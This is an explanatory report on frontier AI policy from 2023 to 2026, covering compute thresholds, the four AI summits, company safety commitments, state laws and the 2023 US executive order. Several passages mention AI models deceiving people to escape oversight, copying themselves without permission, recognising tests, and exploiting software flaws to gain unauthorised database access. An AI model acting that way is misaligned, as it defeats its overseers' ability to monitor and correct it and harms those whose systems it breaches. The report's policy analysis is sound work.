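# Frontier AI policy from 2023 to 2026: maturation or reversal?

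## What is frontier AI policy, and how could one tell whether it matured?

Frontier AI policy consists of the promises, orders and laws that governments use to try to manage the most capable general-purpose AI models. In mid-2023 almost no government had a rule written for such models. By late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each had one, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, and the UK and the US each ran a public body that tests models. In between, governments withdrew some of their first measures, renamed the testing bodies, and then began to add rules again. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds both a political turn away from safety since 2023 and an emerging consensus on what developers should have to do.

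### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out multi-step tasks, unlike a program built only to filter spam. Any list of frontier models goes out of date quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 among its examples from March 2025, and none of them would qualify now. An earlier proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), used the term for leading models that might plausibly be capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It also acknowledged that no definition was yet precise enough to put into law.

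Lawmakers need a threshold that a company can apply before it knows what its new model can do. Most have based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip then common in AI data centres, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order and in California's law, would take roughly 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would take about 1,000.

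Training compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. It rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. It has also tracked ability, as shown by scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts text. Still, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute only a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold to serve as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention. They would then base precautions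 on tests of the model itself.

By the end of 2026, training compute looked less reliable as a proxy for capability. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an older example from the same disclosure: three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after their main training runs, yet their scores on Anthropic's own capability index rose from 130 to 140. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models and that the company had been proposing 10^25 since June. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models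 are covered. By estimates that CSIS cites, only three notable models were above 10^26 in May 2026, while around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26.

### The harms in view

Frontier AI policy aims to prevent a short list of severe harms. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, covers the main ones. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It might find and exploit software flaws, or help a person do so. Or its developers might lose control of it, so that it acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily stop it. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novice weapon-makers. The cyber risk has since become the least theoretical of the three. *Trust but Verify*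 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points to models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

US state laws generally define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Rules on AI used in hiring or lending, which the EU classifies under "high-risk systems", are a separate branch of law, though politicians and newspapers often confuse them with frontier AI rules.

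### Instruments, from weakest to strongest

Governments have used five kinds of instrument, which differ in force and in how easily someone can undo them.

| Instrument | What it is | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A joint statement by governments | Any signatory, by ignoring it | At once |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company or state | Whoever made it | At once |
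| Executive order | A president's instruction to federal agencies | The president or a successor; courts; Congress | A day, by signature |
| Statute | A law passed by a legislature | The legislature; courts; for a US state law, also Congress | Usually months or years |
| Enforced rule | A legal duty whose regulator opens cases and imposes penalties | Whoever can change the law, or whoever controls the regulator | Slowly by repeal, quickly by neglect |

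The boundaries between these kinds of policy are not sharp. No court can enforce a voluntary commitment as such, but the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, so breaking a public promise carries some legal risk. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it can impose duties on private companies only where an existing statute lets the president do so.

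Congress can displace state statutes, a power known as preemption, without any vote in the states that passed them. A draft bill from one Republican and one Democratic member of the House would have displaced them for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The top rung can also fail without any change in the law. If a government cuts the regulator's staff or appoints a head who opens no cases, the statute remains in force but loses most of its effect.

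### The starting point in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months heads of government were discussing AI. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI was publicly asking for a licensing system for powerful models. Also in May, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

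The first concrete result came on 21 July 2023, when those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July.

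The July 2023 commitments were limited. In the White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released. The text also did not specify what should follow from a bad test result, and GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* observed that the companies had not explained how red-teaming would affect their decisions to release models. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to remain in effect until regulation on the same issues replaced them.

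### Why the record matters

Many arguments about AI risk rest on the value of more time. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presenting the company's own training data and offering to work on shared measures. Such proposals are mainly about what laboratories would do with a delay. The wider case for delay often also assumes that governments, given a few more years, would write rules, hire people who can test models, and learn to enforce those rules.

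The period since mid-2023 is the most direct test of that assumption so far, because governments had a warning, an agenda and more than three years. The test is imperfect because nobody had slowed the technology. An agreed pause might make governments focus in a way that ordinary politics did not, or it might reduce the pressure on them to act.

Governments sometimes have good reason to hold back. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a rule written too early can entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. So whether withdrawing a rule counts as a reversal depends mostly on what came after it. Policy matures if later measures keep the earlier gains and add binding force, coverage, technical capacity or enforcement. It reverses if governments withdraw a measure or strip it of substance without replacing it with something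 of equal force.

### Six tests

No statute or standards body defines maturity in this field. The rest of this report uses its own six-part measure, and a reader who weights the parts differently may reach a different conclusion.

1. Binding force. Does a developer that ignores the measure break the law?
2. Coverage. Does the measure reach the companies that build the most capable models at the time, wherever they are based? A compute threshold set too high can fail here without anyone amending a word.
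3. Technical capacity. Can a public body check a developer's claims for itself? This has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are in a test. Access is a problem as well. When the independent evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.
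4. Enforcement. Has a regulator opened cases, demanded changes or imposed penalties? Powers that exist on paper do not count.
5. Survival. Did the measure outlast a change of government, in substance as well as in name?
6. Pace. Did policy gain on the technology or fall further behind? On the index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best models' rate of improvement rose by about 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

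A comparable assessment suggests that capacity and enforcement should be judged separately from the existence of rules and institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were for frontier risks as of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Because the assessment covers only one point in time, it can't show whether policy matured.

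The White House commitments survived a change of administration, but the government did not enforce them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, and eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. A company that kept its promises without publishing evidence would also score badly, so the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Nobody in government was responsible for checking whether the low-scoring companies had kept their promises. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' promises stayed in place, probably because they asked so little of the new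 administration that it had no reason to attack them.

### Timeline

CSIS recounts most of these events up to June 2026.

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires reports on models above 10^26 FLOP.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: Leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
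- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit, and the UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
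- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities.
- June 2026: A new US executive order sets up voluntary government access to models before release.
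- July 2026: The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postpones the AI Act's high-risk rules.
- By October 2026: Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers.

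## What did the AI summits agree, and what became of their promises?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits produced declarations and voluntary commitments but no treaty. These had no legal force, so a promise could constrain a developer only if someone later passed a law or built an institution to carry it out. The table covers the text that the most countries signed at each summit. The EU signed all four texts.

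| Summit | Countries | US | China | UK | Severe risks from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Named, up to "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Named in detail, with a plan for common thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | Refused | Signed | Refused | Not named; one paragraph on trust and safety |
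| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not named; one short passage on security |

### Bletchley: a shared warning and a plan to test

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that nobody fully understood what frontier AI could do. New Zealand signed in October 2024.

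The summit's diplomatic achievement was getting China and the United States to sign the same warning, though it didn't commit either country to any specific action. The signatories resolved to study the risks together and to write "risk-based policies" at home, which they accepted might differ by country. They assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

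A smaller group went further on the second day. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, met ten companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, to discuss government testing of new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. They planned to pay for public testing capacity and, when it was safe, to share results with other countries where a model would be available. The statement did not specify who would choose the tests, how long testers would have, or what would happen if a model did badly.

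The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published by the UK government as host, describes the same deal in firmer terms, as an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". It also records the companies' promise to support independent evaluation of their next models. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit to do this work. The institute's first task was to have tests ready for the models expected in 2024.

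The chair's summary also lists ideas that participants raised and put off to later summits. Several thought that voluntary commitments would have to become law "in due course". Others suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, at least for models above a certain level of ability, or that governments might start testing models during training. Another suggestion was an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. These ideas are useful for judging the later summits because they show how far some participants were willing to go in 2023.

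### Seoul: the companies' eight commitments

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its best-known product was a set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These covered what a developer should do after a bad test result, which the White House commitments of 2023 had not. Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

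Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Take outside evaluators' results into account where appropriate.
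2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Explain how the company chose them, give examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
3. Describe the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting unreleased model weights from theft.
4. Lay down in advance what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Continue only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case, commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
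5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and keep checking that the safeguards are adequate.
6. Assign people, responsibilities and resources inside the company to carry out the first five commitments.
7. Tell the public how this is going, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as the company's home government.
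8. Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the risks and in checking that the company follows its framework.

The fourth commitment is the strongest promise in any of the summit texts. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that the companies' task was to set limits "beyond which they won't release their models".

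How much the promise constrains a company depends on the second commitment, because each company sets its own thresholds. Governments contribute to them only "as appropriate". The company also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and it may later revise its whole approach if it publishes its reasons. A developer could therefore comply by setting a threshold so high that no model reaches it. However, the text also says it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. A framework that meets this standard gives outsiders something specific to check, although the Seoul summit gave nobody the job of checking. Compliance was uneven.

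Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, signed on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, whose model had startled the industry in January, had not signed, but it had joined sixteen other Chinese companies in a separate set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie interpreted the two sets of commitments as a quiet agreement between leading American and Chinese developers that safeguards were necessary. The American and Chinese governments had made little progress on an agreement of their own.

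### Seoul: the governments' plans

On 21 May the leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had backed testing at Bletchley signed a declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. Both appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders said they aimed to build an international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies, whose members might share information about models, monitor incidents, and design tests together.

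Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. It describes two severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration did: models that give non-state actors real help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Common thresholds would have addressed the main weakness of the companies' promises, which let each developer choose its own definition of "intolerable".

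China attended the Seoul summit in person and joined the ministers' discussion, but it is not on the UK government's list of signatories. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are not on the list either.

### Paris: a wider agenda and two refusals

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and the next was the AI Seoul Summit. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it, with India as co-host, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) gives priority to wider access to AI, competition, jobs, the environment and international coordination. The signatories also called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", as well as "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory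 of AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency.

In the one paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they single out is to the integrity of information. They do not mention weapons, loss of control or the ministers' thresholds.

The organisers had a case for the change, because AI was already affecting jobs, electricity demand and the gap between rich and poor countries, and most of the world had been absent from Bletchley. Participants at Bletchley had already disagreed about which risks should come first, and many had wanted governments to treat present harms as urgently as frontier risks. The wider agenda also drew in more partners. The French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counts 91 in a coalition on AI and the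 environment, including 37 technology companies. DW reported that President Macron favoured cutting red tape in his closing address but argued that trustworthy AI still needed rules.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" as it ended, and wanted future meetings to deal more urgently with the technology's security risks. The critics have the stronger case on one point, because France could have widened the agenda without dropping the old one. Ministers had aimed to have their proposals on severe risk ready for Paris, and the summit could have reported progress on them in a single paragraph.

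The United States and the UK both refused to sign. The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best evidence of them is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Spectator, in *Read*, quotes him as saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

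In the rest of the speech, Vance made four more specific points, which Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) gives in full: American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and it should create jobs. He argued that restrictions would protect established companies from new competitors. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms, and complained about the cost of complying with the EU's rules on online content and data protection. He still asked for an international system of rules, but one that encourages the technology "rather than strangles it".

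The UK gave the opposite reason for not signing. In a letter to a fellow peer, Baroness Twycross, a government minister, wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security (Twycross, 2025). The UK did sign separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Many observers doubted that this explanation was complete. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the statement that the government could disagree with, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked the credibility the UK had earned on AI safety. UKAI, a trade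 body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the US. The UK also weakened its official explanation a year later in New Delhi, when it endorsed a declaration that is no clearer about global governance and does not mention national security.

### New Delhi: nearly everyone signs

India's AI Impact Summit took place in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations backed the declaration at its release. The list of supporters published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. It includes the United States, China, the UK, Russia, Iran and Ukraine.

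The declaration has seven themes, including access to computing resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. The signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary scheme under most of them. The passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to addressing frontier safety. In it, the signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and mention the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

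Some leading developers also made new promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). The first concerns data on real-world AI use, and the second concerns testing models in more languages and settings. Both could help governments plan for changes in the labour market, but neither covers when a company should hold back a dangerous model.

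Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the week brought substantial investment but few binding commitments. Many participants had hoped for a way for middle-sized powers to shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. The declaration does address that hope. For a country without its own frontier developer, affordable access to AI may matter more than a threshold that only a handful of foreign firms could cross.

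The United States, China and the UK all signed at Bletchley and again in New Delhi, but the two agreements are hard to compare. At Bletchley they agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, a question the New Delhi text left out. The number of signatures is a poor measure of cooperation on frontier models, because it tripled while the part of the agenda that dealt with those models disappeared.

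### The report and the network

Two products of the early summits continued regardless of what each host wanted to discuss. One is the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK commissioned it at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report from a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, with advisers from the participating countries. An interim edition, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

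The report was still timed to the summits, but it no longer got much attention at them. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions it. Participants in Paris instead reaffirmed their support for a scientific panel under the United Nations. The report probably survived because the UK organised and paid for it, so no later host had to agree to renew it. It gives officials in many countries a common account of the evidence, but it makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to act on its findings.

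The other is the network of institutes that leaders had proposed in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China, home to the strongest developers outside the United States, was not one of them. Members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods, for example to see whether its safeguards also work in languages other than English.

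In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK and US institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The new name describes technical work that an American administration hostile to talk of safety could still support, which is probably why the United States stayed in. The network remains a weak policy instrument because it can help its members test models better but cannot make companies submit models for testing.

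### The Manchester Compact

The next attempt to raise frontier risk with leaders is to come through the G20, the group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. The UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI. Switzerland is to host the next summit in the AI series in Geneva the same year.

Under the American presidency, G20 members endorsed an AI Prosperity Compact in September 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is mainly about productivity, industry and skills, and supports "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to AI deployment". TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all the members agreed governments should be cautious about creating new regulators for AI, though they still differed widely on oversight and safety.

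Less than three months later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed what he called a Manchester Compact. He told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, and that systems able to improve themselves could escape people's understanding and control. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

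- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and the companies.

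In substance, this returns to the Bletchley and Seoul agenda but gives priority to loss of control. Prompt incident reporting and independent checks would go beyond what companies promised in Seoul, where they had only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". Working through the G20 has the advantage of including China, which was outside both the testing agreement and the network. But the G20's membership is also the main difficulty. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails but warns that the plan needs the US and China on board. Both countries have just endorsed a compact that favours existing regulators. The Manchester Compact may also end as another declaration, since the four guardrails do not yet specify what a developer would have to do or who would check.

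The British plan also delays legislation at home. In July 2025 Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by December 2026 ministers wanted international agreement before introducing a dedicated bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

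### What lapsed, what continued and what became law

The clearest loss is the plan for common risk thresholds, which governments let drop after Seoul. As a result, two companies can apply their own frameworks to similar test results and reach opposite decisions about release without either breaking a promise. The Paris and New Delhi signatories also did not take up the proposal that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it.

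The UK and US government institutes kept testing models under their new names, and they still depend on companies' cooperation, much as the Bletchley statement had envisaged. In 2023, such testing was expected to become routine before every major release, with governments sharing the results, but that expectation faded.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and New York and Illinois have passed related laws. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. These laws are roughly what participants at Bletchley meant by putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course". The promise to withhold a dangerous model has become law less fully. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a developer there is bound to stop only to the extent that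 its framework commits it to.

Governments other than those that led the summits did most of this lawmaking. In the United States, the states passed laws but Congress passed no equivalent. The UK, which hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul one, still has no frontier AI law.

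## What did the 2023 US executive order require, and what survived its revocation?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It was the first federal measure to put legal duties on frontier developers, and it lasted just under fifteen months. Most of the order gave federal agencies instructions on subjects such as discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI, and only a few pages covered the duties on developers.

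### What developers had to report

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a frontier model. It defined this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

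Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies that were developing such models, or showed an intent to, to report on:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to give the government the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The White House commitments of July 2023 had already covered much of this testing, but the order gave the government a new right to see the results. It did not give the government power to block a release, however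 bad the results were.

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would probably have missed them. Both figures were provisional until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it was to update regularly.

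A Biden official reportedly said at a briefing that the White House had set the threshold of 10^26 operations to exclude existing models but probably catch the next state-of-the-art ones, according to *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis from the time by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 had taken 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the threshold. The firm expected some companies to build models just below the threshold, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below American export limits.

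Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The duty covered any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which Morrison Foerster equated to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, though real training runs are slower. The reports would therefore have shown officials where the next covered model could come from. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented chips for very large training runs.

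### Did the president have the power?

A president's power to bind private companies by executive order must come from the Constitution or from Congress. To require the reports on models and clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that mainly serves to secure supplies. A president can use it to make firms put defence contracts first, or to lend to and subsidise producers of critical goods, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The Defense Production Act also lets the president demand information needed to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

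Industry lobbyists and Republican politicians soon objected that the Act was not meant for this. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, set out the argument in full. Mehra accepted that the information clause was broad, but argued that it could serve only the Act's purposes, and that presidents had mostly used the Act to obtain tangible things. Truman expanded war industry with it, Reagan supported rare-earth mining and microelectronics, and Trump ordered ventilators during the pandemic. Mehra argued that AI was not in short supply, and that the reports looked more like groundwork for future regulation than help for defence production. Mehra also thought courts might apply the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight.

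Commerce argued in the Federal Register (2024) that national defence would soon depend on these models, because manufacturers were already using AI in military aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software. It said officials therefore needed to know who was developing the most powerful models, whether those models were reliable enough for defence work, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. Some independent lawyers also thought the Act was suitable. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) listed it among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI.

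Mehra's argument is weaker on the order's purpose than on its method. The concerns about fraud, bias and lost jobs that Mehra quotes come from the order's opening sections. The reporting section covers biological weapons, software exploits and models that copy themselves, all of which plainly bear on national security. Mehra even thought courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. It is harder to say whether a president may use a law about production to monitor dangers when there is no shortage to fix, and no court had ruled on this by the time the order was revoked.

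### What agencies had done by January 2025

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. By the order's first anniversary, agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks, all on schedule, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). That count is the administration's own, and it doesn't measure whether AI became safer.

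Most of NIST's work under the order was due within 270 days. In July 2024 the agency published two voluntary guides, one on the risks of generative AI and one on developing such systems securely. The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST, released a draft guide to preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models the same month. It was still a draft when Biden left office.

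The survey was a one-off, so in September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Commerce would keep the answers confidential. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The rule would also count clusters spread over more than one data centre if the connections between the machines were fast enough.

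Few companies would have had to do any of this. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that complying would take them 5,000 hours of work a year in total. It acknowledged that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to compute thresholds. That objection looks stronger now that Anthropic has disclosed how many of its 2026 models fell below 10^26.

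The comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, and Commerce never finalized it.

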